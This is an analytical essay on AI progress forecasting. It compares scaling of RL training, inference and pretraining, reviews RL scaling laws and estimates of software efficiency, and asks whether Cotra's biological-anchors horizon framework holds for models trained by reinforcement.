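RL training stops being cheap to scale once it costs as much as pretraining. From that point, a tenfold increase in RL training multiplies the total training cost by (1 + 10) / 2 = 5.5, and each further tenfold increase multiplies it by almost ten. Ord estimated that developers had already increased RL training about a millionfold while at most doubling their total training cost. Another millionfold increase would use about as much electricity as the world produces in five years. He concluded that developers were close to the end of cheap RL scaling and would have to rely mainly on inference.

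### Epoch AI's reply

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026) agrees with Ord that, for tasks a model can already solve with enough inference, more inference is often a better use of compute than more RL training. But RL training also lets models do some tasks that they couldn't do before with any amount of inference, so there is no exchange rate between the two for those tasks.

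The reply's main objection is that Ord's evidence is thin. He read slopes from a few points on charts without numbers, and such slopes often depend on details that outsiders don't know. Better algorithms can also make the slope steeper. In one published comparison, performance improved more than twice as fast with added compute under a training recipe called ScaleRL as under GRPO, a widely used RL algorithm. OpenAI had little reason to make RL training efficient for o1 and o3, when RL was still a small part of the total cost.

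If RL training became twice as efficient in this sense, its slope would equal the slope for inference, and the squaring rule would no longer apply. A gain the size of a GPT generation would then take 1,000 times more RL training instead of 1,000,000. A developer could increase RL training a thousandfold within several years, but not a millionfold. The ScaleRL comparison used much less compute than o1 and o3, so it shows only that slopes can differ this much between recipes.

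Epoch AI also argues that even heavy inference becomes cheaper over time. The cost of reaching a fixed level of capability seems to fall by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 each year, because of cheaper chips, smaller models and shorter reasoning. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach 27% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold, but a threefold drop in eight months is equivalent to about fivefold a year.

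At these rates, in two to three years a task that needs a hundred times more inference will cost what the cheaper version costs today. Epoch AI warns that the trend may partly reflect small models that do better on benchmarks than in real use. Falling costs also don't help the first users of a new capability, who pay the full price.

### Scaling laws for RL training

Ord and Epoch AI were arguing about a curve that nobody outside the companies had measured at that scale. For pretraining, researchers have long had scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to small runs that predict the results of larger ones. Since 2025, several groups have tried to find similar formulas for RL training.

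Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly on training a model with 8 billion parameters to solve mathematics problems. They kept 1,000 problems out of the training set and measured how often the model solved them as training went on. An S-shaped curve fitted the results:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

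- R(C) is the share of attempts that succeed after C units of RL compute, and R₀ is the share at the start.
- A is the ceiling, the success rate that the model approaches with unlimited RL compute.
- C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain.
- B sets how steep the curve is.

Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run, and it closely predicted the results up to 100,000 GPU-hours. For this run they used ScaleRL, a recipe they had assembled from existing methods and the same one that appears in Epoch AI's reply.

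Ord's straight lines have no such ceiling, although he assumed they were the middle of an S-shaped curve. In one of the fits, B is 2.01, which means a model goes from 10% to 90% of its total gain with only nine times as much compute. After that, more RL training of the same kind adds very little. In an experiment with a less refined recipe, more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Longer answers and larger batches also raised it.

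A bigger model also has a higher ceiling. Llama 4 Scout, a much larger model than the one in the main experiments, outperformed the smaller model with a sixth of the RL compute. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) similarly reports that, in puzzle experiments covering 11 pretraining budgets, models with more pretraining were better starting points for RL. The value of RL training depends on the pretrained model, so a fixed exchange rate can hold only over a limited range.

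Other groups have fitted a simpler law, in which each tenfold increase in RL compute brings the same gain. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) charts the model's success rate rising this way with the number of RL training steps, and the model also improves steadily on tasks outside its training data. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes similar gains over thousands of steps. Both companies are describing their own products. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) found a comparable pattern in mathematics for models of different sizes. Larger models trained more efficiently, but this advantage levelled off as models grew.

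In October 2026, Cheng, Huang and colleagues tested both kinds of formula on Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They fitted the curves to the first 200 steps of training, then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. Both formulas fitted the early data almost equally well. After step 200, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on mathematics and coding began to level off. The predictions were good for mathematics but less reliable for coding and planning.

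Researchers have tested these laws over a much smaller range than the six orders of magnitude Ord's estimate covers. The longest extrapolation by Khatri and colleagues was slightly less than threefold.

In the widest test so far, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained small networks to play the games Starpilot and Craftax (*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, 2026). They compared the networks' scores on the same levels and rated each network with a version of Elo, the chess rating system. Ratings rose by about 241 points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax for every tenfold increase in compute. On the usual Elo scale, this means a network with ten times more compute gets the better score about four times out of five. This scaling law held when the researchers extrapolated it over up to two orders of magnitude. The raw game scores were much less predictable,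 and the researchers doubt that every RL environment has a scaling law.

Cheng and colleagues also compared RL training with inference by letting models try each problem up to 1,024 times. After RL training, models usually solved more problems on the first attempt, but with 1,024 attempts the original model often solved more, especially in mathematics. In those cases, RL training was a substitute for repeated sampling that used less compute per use but worked on a narrower range of problems. On BoxNet, a planning task, RL training of Qwen3-14B raised the success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024. This supports Epoch AI's view that RL training can sometimes do more than save inference, although the original model might still catch up with more attempts.

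### When RL training catches up with pretraining

Five months before Ord's essay, Josh You of Epoch AI argued that growth in RL training compute must slow once RL training is as large as the largest training runs. RL compute had grown tenfold in about four months from o1 to o3, but once it reaches that size it can grow only as fast as total training compute, about fourfold a year.

The date depends on how large RL runs were in early 2025, which OpenAI hadn't disclosed. Josh You's best clue was DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with benchmark scores close to o1's. Epoch AI estimated that its RL training took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, or 20% of the compute used to pretrain its base model. The largest training runs at the time exceeded 10^26 FLOP. Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra had used about 10^23 FLOP for RL, and Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning less than 10^20. However, both had first been trained on the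 written reasoning of other models, so their RL compute was a poor guide to how much o1 and o3 had needed.

Suppose RL training uses 10^24 FLOP and the largest training runs use 10^26. If RL training grows tenfold every four months, it grows 1,000 times in a year, while the largest runs grow four times. The hundredfold gap therefore shrinks by a factor of 250 a year and closes in about ten months. After that, RL training can grow only as fast as the largest runs, so its next tenfold increase takes 20 months instead of four.

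In this example, growth in RL training compute slows from a thousandfold to fourfold from one year to the next. Under Ord's squaring rule, the yearly capability gain from RL compute would then fall from the equivalent of about 32 times more inference to the equivalent of only twice as much.

A mistake about the starting point matters less. Khatri and colleagues report that DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute, to train R1-Zero, a version of R1 trained with RL alone. This is about a fifth of the share that Epoch AI estimated for R1. The two figures are for different models, and one is measured in GPU-hours and the other in FLOP. But if RL training did start five times lower, it would catch up only three or four months later.

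### What developers have disclosed

xAI seems to have got there faster than in this example. Its chart at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested equal amounts of compute for pretraining and RL. If the chart is accurate and Grok 4 took 5 × 10^26 FLOP in all, its RL training used about 400 times as much compute as Epoch AI estimates for DeepSeek-R1's. In October, Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not yet using quite as much compute for RL as for pretraining, but were probably close.

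Evidence on RL's share of training compute in 2026 is poor. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear not to have published theirs. Meta reports its RL training in steps, which outsiders can't convert into a share. *DeepSeek V4*, an unsigned technical summary, puts post-training at more than 10% of the pretraining cost for DeepSeek's V3.2 and gives no figure for V4. *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a blog post by the marketing company Digital Applied, reports that the coding company Cursor disclosed using more compute for Composer 1.5's RL than for pretraining its base model. Even if that is right, RL training can use more compute than the pretraining of a modest base model and still be far smaller than the largest training runs.

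Industry reports also indicate that RL compute is growing. In June 2025, SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* described spending on RL as generally small compared with pretraining. Its later *RL Environments and RL for Science* attributes 18 months of OpenAI's progress to post-training and more RL compute. It claims that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all use GPT-4o as their base model, which OpenAI has not confirmed.

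You's prediction that RL training would soon become a large part of the total was probably right, but without figures nobody can tell when its growth slowed at most companies. He also thought that progress in reasoning models might slow afterwards. METR found that Anthropic's models improved almost twice as fast after October 2025, which counts against a slowdown at that company at least. This doesn't disprove the argument about RL compute, because other things improved in the same period. OpenAI's perplexity chart suggests that pretraining, for example, was advancing again. He had also allowed that progress might not slow, because much of the earlier progress might have come from better data and algorithms.

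### The supply of RL tasks

A developer with enough chips can still run out of useful tasks. RL algorithms such as GRPO have the model attempt each problem several times and compare the results. If every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, the model learns nothing from the problem. As the model improves, more of its problems become too easy, so it needs a continuing supply of new ones that it can solve only some of the time. Khatri and colleagues permanently dropped any problem that their model solved at least 90% of the time, and this raised the model's performance ceiling.

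Josh You thought the difficulty of finding, writing or generating enough varied problems might limit RL training before compute did. He was also unsure how well models would apply what they learned in mathematics and coding to tasks where success is harder to judge.

Cheng and colleagues found that gains from RL training in one field often don't carry over to others. Training on mathematics improved mathematics scores, but it raised some scores in other fields and lowered others. When Qwen and Google's Gemma were trained on the same problems, their scores on the same unrelated test often moved in opposite directions. Adding 5,000 coding problems improved Qwen's coding without improving everything else. If this also holds for the largest models, developers need separate tasks for each kind of work they want to automate, and compute alone can't replace those tasks.

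Developers have started buying such tasks in large numbers. *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026) reports that Scale AI, a data supplier to DeepMind, Meta and Apple, now works mostly on RL. Epoch AI, replying to Ord, says that much of the effort since o3 has gone into extending RL to new fields. This probably improves models in ways the AIME charts can't show, and it makes the charts a worse guide to the effect of the next tenfold increase in RL compute.

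### How far inference can grow

More inference doesn't require new training tasks, but it uses chips every time someone runs the model. A company can easily give a few users, or its own researchers, a hundred times more compute per question. To do the same for everyone, it would need a hundred times more inference capacity or much more efficient models. OpenAI already used about half of its compute for inference in 2025, so moving the rest from research would only double its inference compute.

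Epoch AI's *AI scaling* gives a headline estimate from November 2026 that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while compute capacity grew 2.6 times. The remaining factor of about 1.8 must come from something other than additional compute, such as more efficient software. If the number of tasks stayed the same, growth of 4.6 times a year would allow about 100 times more inference per task after three years, which is worth 10 to 100 times more pretraining by Ord's earlier range. The number of tasks is unlikely to stay the same, so inference per task will probably grow more slowly. Over the same three years, frontier training compute would grow 125 times at its recent rate of five times a year.

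## Can gains from RL training be counted as effective compute?

Effective compute has only two factors, training compute and software efficiency, so a forecaster who uses it has to decide how to assign the gains from RL training to them. SemiAnalysis credits post-training and RL compute for improvements that may be the same ones Redwood Research attributes to better algorithms.

### Three ways to count the same gain

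Nobody observes software efficiency directly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) explains that researchers usually assume C = A × T, where C is an index of capability, T is training compute and A is software efficiency. They then calculate A as C / T. Anything that improves a model without adding much to T is therefore counted as software efficiency. Economists estimate productivity in a similar way, as the growth that extra labour and capital don't explain.

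RL training did this when it was new. If o1's extra training added at most a tenth to GPT-4o's training compute but improved the model as much as ten times the pretraining compute would have, then T rose by a factor of at most 1.1, and A must have risen at least ninefold. The forecaster records a large software improvement, although part of it came from spending compute on RL.

A forecaster could instead count RL as training compute and give each RL FLOP more weight than a pretraining FLOP. The weight can't stay fixed, because RL brings smaller returns per FLOP as a developer does more of it. A forecaster could also model RL as a separate input with its own growth rate and scaling curve. This is the most accurate option in principle, but it requires scaling laws for RL, which Cunningham and colleagues describe as still largely unpublished.

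How a forecaster counts gains from RL can change a forecast by years. Suppose that models improve in one year as much as they would from a 35-fold increase in effective compute. Hardware compute grew 3.5-fold, which leaves a factor of 10. Ordinary software progress accounts for a factor of 3 of this, and a thousandfold increase in RL compute accounts for the remaining 3.3. A forecaster who treats the whole factor of 10 as software progress will expect effective compute to keep growing 35-fold a year, which closes a millionfold gap in 3.9 years. But a developer can increase RL compute a thousandfold from a small base only once. After that, RL compute grows with the rest of training compute, which the forecaster has already counted. Effective compute then grows 3.5 × 3 = 10.5-fold a year, and the gap takes 5.9 years to close.

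### How forecasters revised the rates

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., Epoch AI, 2024) is the source of the usual starting point, an estimate that software progress triples effective compute each year. The study covers only pretraining, and its estimate combines gains from better algorithms and better data.

When Greenblatt of Redwood Research raised that rate to 4.5 in May 2025, he also lowered his estimate of growth in training compute from 4.5 times a year to 3.5. Few companies had kept in use a model trained with much more compute than GPT-4. Part of the earlier growth also came from longer training runs, and he expected runs to stop getting longer because a long run misses improvements that researchers find after it starts.

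The two changes almost cancel out, since the old rates combine to 13.5 times a year and Greenblatt's to 16. However, more of the growth now comes from software, and he expected compute growth to slow by around 2029 as investment or chip manufacturing reached its limits. If compute stopped growing, effective compute would still grow 4.5 times a year at his software rate, compared with 3 times at the old one. He left open how much of the improvement from o1 to o3 should count as software progress. He also guessed that companies could use only about 30 times more RL compute than o3 used before they ran out of existing chips.

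Ho made a larger revision in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026). He guesses that software efficiency grows about 10× a year when post-training is included, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. He drew on several earlier estimates, including one from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines many benchmarks into one capability score.

| Source | Yearly software gain | Range |
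|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 (95% interval, from updated data) |
| Redwood Research | 4.5 times | none given |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | 6 times | 2 to 50 (95% intervals across model families) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, direct comparison of models | 10 times | 2 to 400 |
| Epoch AI, Ho's guess | 10 times | 2 to 50 (80% interval) |

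If hardware compute grows 3.5 times a year, a millionfold gap takes 7.1 years to close at the low end of Ho's interval and 2.7 years at the high end. Ho suggests that his guess is rough and could easily change.

The ranges are wide because estimating them requires each model's training compute, score and release date, and companies have disclosed little about compute since 2024. One common method tracks how much training compute models need to reach a given capability level. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that pace continued for a year, the compute required would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million. Ho treats such results as outliers, but with only a handful of models on each trend line, one unusual pair can shift the estimate a lot.

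### What the step to reasoning models was worth

Ho and Berg (2025), in *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, tried to measure the value of reasoning training in pretraining compute. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the benchmark scores and training compute of earlier models from one company, then used it to estimate how much pretraining compute an ordinary model would need to match a reasoning model's score. Dividing that amount by the base model's actual training compute gives the compute-equivalent gain.

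Between GPT-4o and o1 at high effort, the gain on GPQA Diamond is about 9 times. Ho and Berg repeated the calculation on two sets of mathematics problems and for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The gains for the Claude models ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central estimate of about 10.

About half of this tenfold gain, on a logarithmic scale, came from the training itself and half from letting the model think longer, so each contributed a factor of about 3.2. The split depends on how long the model thinks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 10 to 20 times more tokens with extended thinking than without it, so a forecaster who counts the full tenfold gain as more efficient training ignores a large increase in the compute needed to run the model.

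The estimate also assumes that each reasoning model differs from its predecessor only in its reasoning training. This is plausible for the Claude pair, because Anthropic called Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Anthropic may have changed other things too.

Converting a tenfold step into a yearly rate requires a guess about how often such steps occur. Spread over two years, the step is a factor of 3.2 a year, which raises a base rate of 3 to about 9.5. Spread over five years, it is a factor of 1.6 a year, which raises the base rate to about 4.7. These results are close to Ho's and Greenblatt's guesses, although neither of them reasoned this way. A forecaster could accept the same evidence about o1 and arrive at either number.

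### Whitfill's objection

All these estimates compare models that companies chose to build, and a company's choice of how much compute to use may depend on how good its software is. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, shows how this can distort the threefold estimate. Leaving out model size, the estimate comes from fitting an equation of this form:

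ln L = ln B − β ln D − g(Y − Y₀)

- L is the prediction loss, D the amount of training data and Y the year. B is a constant, and Y₀ is the reference year.
- β is how much the loss falls when a developer adds data.
- g is how much it falls each year with the same amount of data.

The yearly rate of software progress is g / β. If companies with better software use less data because they need less to stay ahead, extra data will appear to help less than it does. The estimate of β will then be too low, and the estimated rate of software progress will be too high. If the companies with the best software also use the most data, both errors are reversed.

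Experiments that keep the algorithms fixed give a β of about 0.37, while Ho's study found about 0.04. Taken at face value, the gap means the study overstated the rate of progress about ninefold, so a threefold yearly gain would shrink to about 13% a year. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument because the studies differ in many other ways. In his simulations with a true rate of 45% a year, the estimate was 16.5% when better software went with more data and 93% when it went with less. Ho concedes that the objection may be devastating for his paper.

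The shift to RL probably makes the problem worse. When new methods lead a company to choose a smaller training run, as OpenAI apparently did with GPT-5, Whitfill's argument implies that software progress will look faster than it is.

### Better at what?

Greenblatt suspected that progress in text prediction, which is all the threefold estimate measures, had fallen somewhat below 3 times a year because companies had turned to RL and to data that helps with real tasks. Estimates based on benchmarks may instead overstate progress, since developers can tune a model for a benchmark without improving it as much at real work. Ho thinks this inflates the estimates only slightly.

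*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates that all imply the compute requirement halves every six to eight months, although they don't all measure the same thing. Two concern the cost of training. The third concerns the cost of running a model, and the post attributes the fall in that cost mostly to distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one.

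Gains also differ between tasks. Ho and Berg found essentially no improvement from reasoning on about a tenth of the benchmarks they checked. Reasoning models did little better at creative writing or at guessing where someone took a photograph. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's compute-equivalent gain at its largest thinking budget was four times as large on competition mathematics as on GPQA Diamond. Ho and Berg suspect that reasoning helps most where a program can check the answer, but they found exceptions.

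This problem predates reasoning models. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) estimates how quickly the compute needed for image classification fell. At 60% accuracy, the requirement halved every 7.7 months, or about threefold a year. At 88% accuracy, close to the best models of the time, it halved every 0.67 months, which would be about 250,000-fold a year. Both rates come from the same benchmark, but the second is too high to plausibly extrapolate over a decade.

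A single rate of software progress hides these differences. The gains on coding tasks may be right for forecasting automated programming, but they could be far too high for forecasting transformative AI, which Cotra defines by economic growth. Cunningham and colleagues therefore also consider a version of their model with separate capabilities for AI research and for the wider economy, where the first can speed up without the second.

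### Improvements that need a large model

Multiplying compute by software efficiency makes sense only if better software helps equally at every scale. To test this, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small language models with two designs, the older LSTM and the Transformer that replaced it. They fitted a curve for each, with L as the prediction loss and C as training compute in FLOP:

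Transformer: L = 1.9 + 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

LSTM: L = 1.9 + 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

The 1.9 is the part of the loss that no model can remove. Because the Transformer's loss falls faster, its advantage grows by a factor of about 2.5 with every tenfold increase in compute. At 10^15 FLOP, an LSTM needs 6.3 times as much compute to match it. At 3 × 10^16 FLOP, it needs 26 times as much. (These are the figures that Epoch AI reports; a revised version of the paper puts the first at 7.9.)

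Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to the compute of 2023's models and estimated that training had become 3,360 times more efficient since 2012. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of this gain came from the Transformer and a better balance between model size and training data (Chinchilla scaling), both of which help larger models more. For small models using 10^16 FLOP, the total gain might be only about 20 times.

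The result depends on extending the LSTM curve about five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments. Changing the gap between the two exponents by a quarter can put the total anywhere between 485 and 35,860, even when the curve still passes through the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP. The finding that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale is much better supported than any estimate of the total.

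If this dependence on scale holds at larger scales, some of the measured software progress is an effect of growing compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses figures from an earlier version of the paper to compare efficiency gains with and without compute growth. From 2017 to 2025, efficiency rose 21,400-fold along the path of compute that developers actually followed, or by a factor of 3.5 a year. It would have risen only 155-fold, or by a factor of 1.9 a year, if compute had stayed at 10^18 FLOP.

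Whether efficiency appears to grow at all can depend on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large Transformers with the same improved design. The models' efficiency grows 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at a constant factor of 2 relative to ordinary Transformers.

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that C = A × T is the wrong equation and offer an extreme alternative, C = min(A, T) × T. Suppose A and T are both 100, so C is 10,000 under either equation. If researchers then raise A to 1,000 without adding compute, the first equation gives 100,000 and the second still gives 10,000. The true value is probably between the two. Researchers may also have found methods that suit large models only because they expected to have more compute, and might have found other methods without that expectation.

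Nobody has measured how the benefit of RL depends on scale as cleanly as Gundlach and colleagues measured this for the Transformer. Forethought thinks the benefit probably does depend on scale, because small models succeed too rarely for RL to have much to reinforce. Beren Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that RL began to work on language models partly because pretrained models had become good enough to earn some reward without further help. Earlier growth in pretraining compute is therefore partly responsible for the gains from RL, and no accounting method can completely separate the two contributions.

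### Data and tasks that money can buy

Ho at first found it hard to believe his own estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year. At that rate, efficiency would have risen a millionfold between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years apart and have fairly similar designs. Scale could account for some of this gain, and better data for much of the rest. Millidge argues that most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is progress in data.

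*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compares about five years of changes to model design, from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, with the improvement in public datasets over a similar period. The result seems to favour data heavily, although Patel and Han call it naive to conclude that work on models mattered much less.

Some of these data gains involve compute that nobody counted. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of the original BERT's capabilities with 3% of BERT's training compute. That is a thirtyfold software improvement only if a researcher leaves out the compute used to train BERT. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability, but it doesn't give the developer a better model than the one it started from. A forecaster who treats the thirtyfold gain as effective compute will wrongly expect it to lead to more capable frontier models.

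Greenblatt adds that bought data and hand-built RL tasks behave more like capital than like ideas. A better algorithm takes little code and multiplies the value of all the compute a company has. RL tasks don't multiply compute in this way, and the company has to keep paying people to make more of them. But he would count a program researchers write to filter data as ordinary software progress. If an AI generates the tasks, the compute it uses could count as training compute. An RL task could therefore count as capital, software progress or training compute, depending on how the company got it.

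How the gains are classified affects how long a forecaster should expect them to last. Companies can buy more tasks quickly while they have money, and Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including RL tasks. If spending levels off, gains from buying data should slow even if researchers keep having good ideas. *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, a forum post introducing Millidge's essay, predicts that data will run out between 2028 and 2031, slowing progress. Cunningham and colleagues are less sure about post-training data, because AI systems could help make it. They treat data as a separate input in their fuller model, but found hardly any estimates of what companies spend on it.

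### When no amount of compute would be enough

A compute-equivalent gain exists only if the old method could reach the same result with enough compute. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an older algorithm may level off below the target, in which case it would need infinite compute. The same problem can arise with Ho and Berg's curves if a reasoning model scores above the level where the curve for ordinary models flattens. Even a finite estimate may describe a training run that nobody could carry out, because there isn't enough text.

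RL training may already have produced such cases, if Epoch AI is right that it brings some tasks within reach for the first time. A timeline model cannot use an infinite gain, so the forecaster can instead measure compute in terms of the new method, but then the requirement must be restated in the same terms. Suppose a tenfold increase in compute now improves a model as much as a thousandfold increase did under the old method. A hundredfold increase is then worth a millionfold increase under the old method. Cotra stated her requirements in FLOP with 2020 algorithms, so a forecaster who combines them with growth measured in the new units will get a date that is much too late.

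### Why forecasters still use one number

Greenblatt knew about most of these problems and still considered effective compute a useful baseline. Cunningham and colleagues use it too, although they called the equation wrong. To calibrate their model roughly, they assume that software efficiency triples each year and affects capability in the same way as training compute. They have some evidence for this simplification, since scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rise almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute over many orders of magnitude. The AI Futures Model, the successor to the AI 2027 forecast, also uses effective compute.

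In defence, Ho argues that several methods, all flawed, suggest a gain of several times a year. He also compares OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3. The two models took about the same training compute, but gpt-oss-20b scores much higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Given how scores rise with compute among OpenAI's non-reasoning models, the difference implies a gain of 2 to 5 times a year. This comparison doesn't depend on a complicated statistical model, though gpt-oss-20b may owe much of its advantage to better data.

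A single growth rate works reasonably well as long as training compute, RL and data keep growing together much as they have before, because the historical rate already includes the effect of all three. It is much less reliable for predicting what would happen if the supply of chips stopped growing, since some past software gains would not have appeared without larger training runs. If a forecaster raises the rate because of reasoning models, the higher rate can last only if developers keep finding improvements of similar size after RL has caught up with pretraining.

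## Do the biological anchors still make sense when models learn by reinforcement?

Cotra's model already had a term for delayed feedback, the horizon length. *Beyond The Last Horizon*, a post by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 forecast, quotes her list of what makes a horizon longer, including rare or noisy feedback, actions whose consequences take a long time to play out, and important situations that seldom come up. Cotra added that RL problems tend to have longer horizons than text prediction.

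The RL training of reasoning models fits this description. A model gets feedback on every token in pretraining, but in RL training it has to write a whole solution first. Toby Ord's essay *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) reports that the first version of DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens per problem on AIME, and a later version about 23,000. Cotra equated GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens with about 3,000 years of human reading, or roughly three tokens a second. At that speed, DeepSeek-R1's solutions take one to two hours, and an agent that writes a million tokens before it gets feedback has a horizon of nearly four days. Both horizons fall in Cotra's medium band, which runs from 17 minutes to about 12 days.

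### What a longer horizon costs

In Cotra's formula, raising the horizon from one second to one hour multiplies the compute required for training by 3,600. The table shows how much later a developer could afford the training run, first if effective compute grows at the rate the early models assumed and then if it grows at the rate Epoch AI measured.

| Horizon for all feedback | Training FLOP | Delay at 3.6-fold growth a year | Delay at 10.7-fold growth a year |
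|---|---|---|---|
| One second | 6.5 × 10^30 | none | none |
| One hour | 2.3 × 10^34 | 6.4 years | 3.5 years |
| One year | 2 × 10^38 | 13.5 years | 7.3 years |

In *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023) used a toy setting to test whether the horizon works as a multiplier. Small networks labelled handwritten digits and got a reward straight after each correct answer. The researchers made the training algorithm credit each reward to earlier answers too, with horizons from 1 to 256 steps. Each digit was independent of the others, so a longer horizon only made it harder to tell which answer had earned the reward. Lengthening the horizon mostly changed the coefficient, not the exponent, of the scaling law for the best model size. That is roughly what Cotra's formula implies, although her horizons differ by a factor of up to a billion, compared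 with 256 in this test.

On harder tasks, a long horizon can hinder learning even with far more data, so treating it as a multiplier can understate the problem. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) tested algorithms that learn simulated robotics tasks from recorded data. Many still performed poorly with up to a billion recorded steps, 1,000 times the usual amount. *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* compares tasks that have the same rules and need the same reasoning but take different numbers of actions. The extra length alone made training severely unstable, because the models had trouble finding successful sequences and working out which actions had mattered. Training with shorter horizons was more stable, and the resulting models also did better on longer versions of the tasks. Developers may therefore be able to avoid much of the difficulty of a long horizon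 by training on shorter ones, but they can't always overcome it with more data.

### Ord's information argument

Ord makes a similar argument by counting bits of information. A language model chooses among 50,000 to 100,000 tokens, so finding out which one comes next provides at most about 16 bits. Most tokens are fairly predictable from the preceding text, and Ord estimates that a model can gain about 3 bits per token during most of pretraining. As a check, he divides GPT-4's capacity of roughly 3 × 10^13 bits by its roughly 10^13 training tokens, which also gives about 3, though OpenAI has published neither number.

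An RL attempt graded only "right" or "wrong" provides at most one bit of information, and it reaches that maximum only when the model succeeds about half the time. At a success rate of 10%, the average is 0.47 bits, and at 1% it is 0.08. If an attempt takes 10,000 tokens, RL provides at most 0.0001 bits per token, 30,000 times less than pretraining. Ord guesses that a model like o3 might write a million tokens for tasks that take a person an hour or two, which would make the difference about 3 million times. He summarises the reduction in information per token as a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

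Applying this factor on top of a longer horizon length would count the same delay twice, because both describe how much computation a model does before it gets feedback. A constant loss of information can't explain Ord's earlier finding that scores rise half as steeply with RL training as with inference. If every bit takes 30,000 times more compute, the line on the chart moves to the right but keeps its slope. The slope changes only if the loss grows during training, for example because the model's attempts get longer.

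Ord points out that his figures are upper limits, and that a model may learn much less in either kind of training. A grader that gives partial credit can provide more than one bit. Bits also differ in value, since it is nearly always useful to know whether a solution worked, but not to know the exact wording of a hasty forum comment.

### Why small RL budgets were enough

Suppose a model had to get all its information from RL, at one bit per 10,000 tokens. To receive as much information as GPT-4 did in pretraining, it would need around 6 × 10^29 FLOP, which is about 30,000 times GPT-4's roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP and about 1,200 times the largest known training run. It would actually learn almost nothing, because an untrained model would practically never solve a problem and earn a reward.

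OpenAI and DeepSeek avoided this problem by starting with pretrained models that could already write, calculate and program. RL mostly had to get the models to use their good methods more often. This takes far less information than learning them from scratch, which explains how o1 could improve so much with perhaps a tenth of GPT-4o's pretraining compute.

Even a large RL budget raises the average horizon only slightly. Suppose a model gets feedback on each of 10^13 tokens in pretraining, then writes another 10^13 tokens in RL, in attempts of 10,000 tokens that each get one piece of feedback. RL uses half of the compute but supplies only 10^9 pieces of feedback. The average horizon rises from one token per piece of feedback to about two, which doubles the training requirement in Cotra's formula. Applying the RL horizon to all the feedback would multiply the requirement by 10,000.

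Cotra considered this possibility. She described a view that text prediction would teach a model most of the useful concepts, so that it would need very little further training to reach human level at particular skills. She initially leaned towards the opposite view, that long-horizon training would account for most of the compute, but ended up very uncertain. She also suggested training a model to carry out short steps of reasoning, chaining many steps together to reach a decision, and then training the model to imitate the result. Reasoning models work in a broadly similar way. But she thought these methods would take a lot of preparation to use fully, and were more likely to reduce horizons to a few minutes in 2030 or 2040 than in 2020.

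Small RL budgets may also have succeeded on a narrower range of tasks than it seems. Ord thinks that RL makes a model very good at the tasks developers train it on, while pretraining improves it at thousands of tasks they didn't target. When DeepMind trained agents on Atari games, learning one game usually made it harder to learn another. Ord expects benchmark progress to become a weaker indicator of untested abilities as RL's share of training grows. If he is right, a transformative model might need separate RL training for many kinds of long task, and the budgets that were enough for mathematics and coding are a poor guide to the total.

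### What is left of the long-horizon anchor

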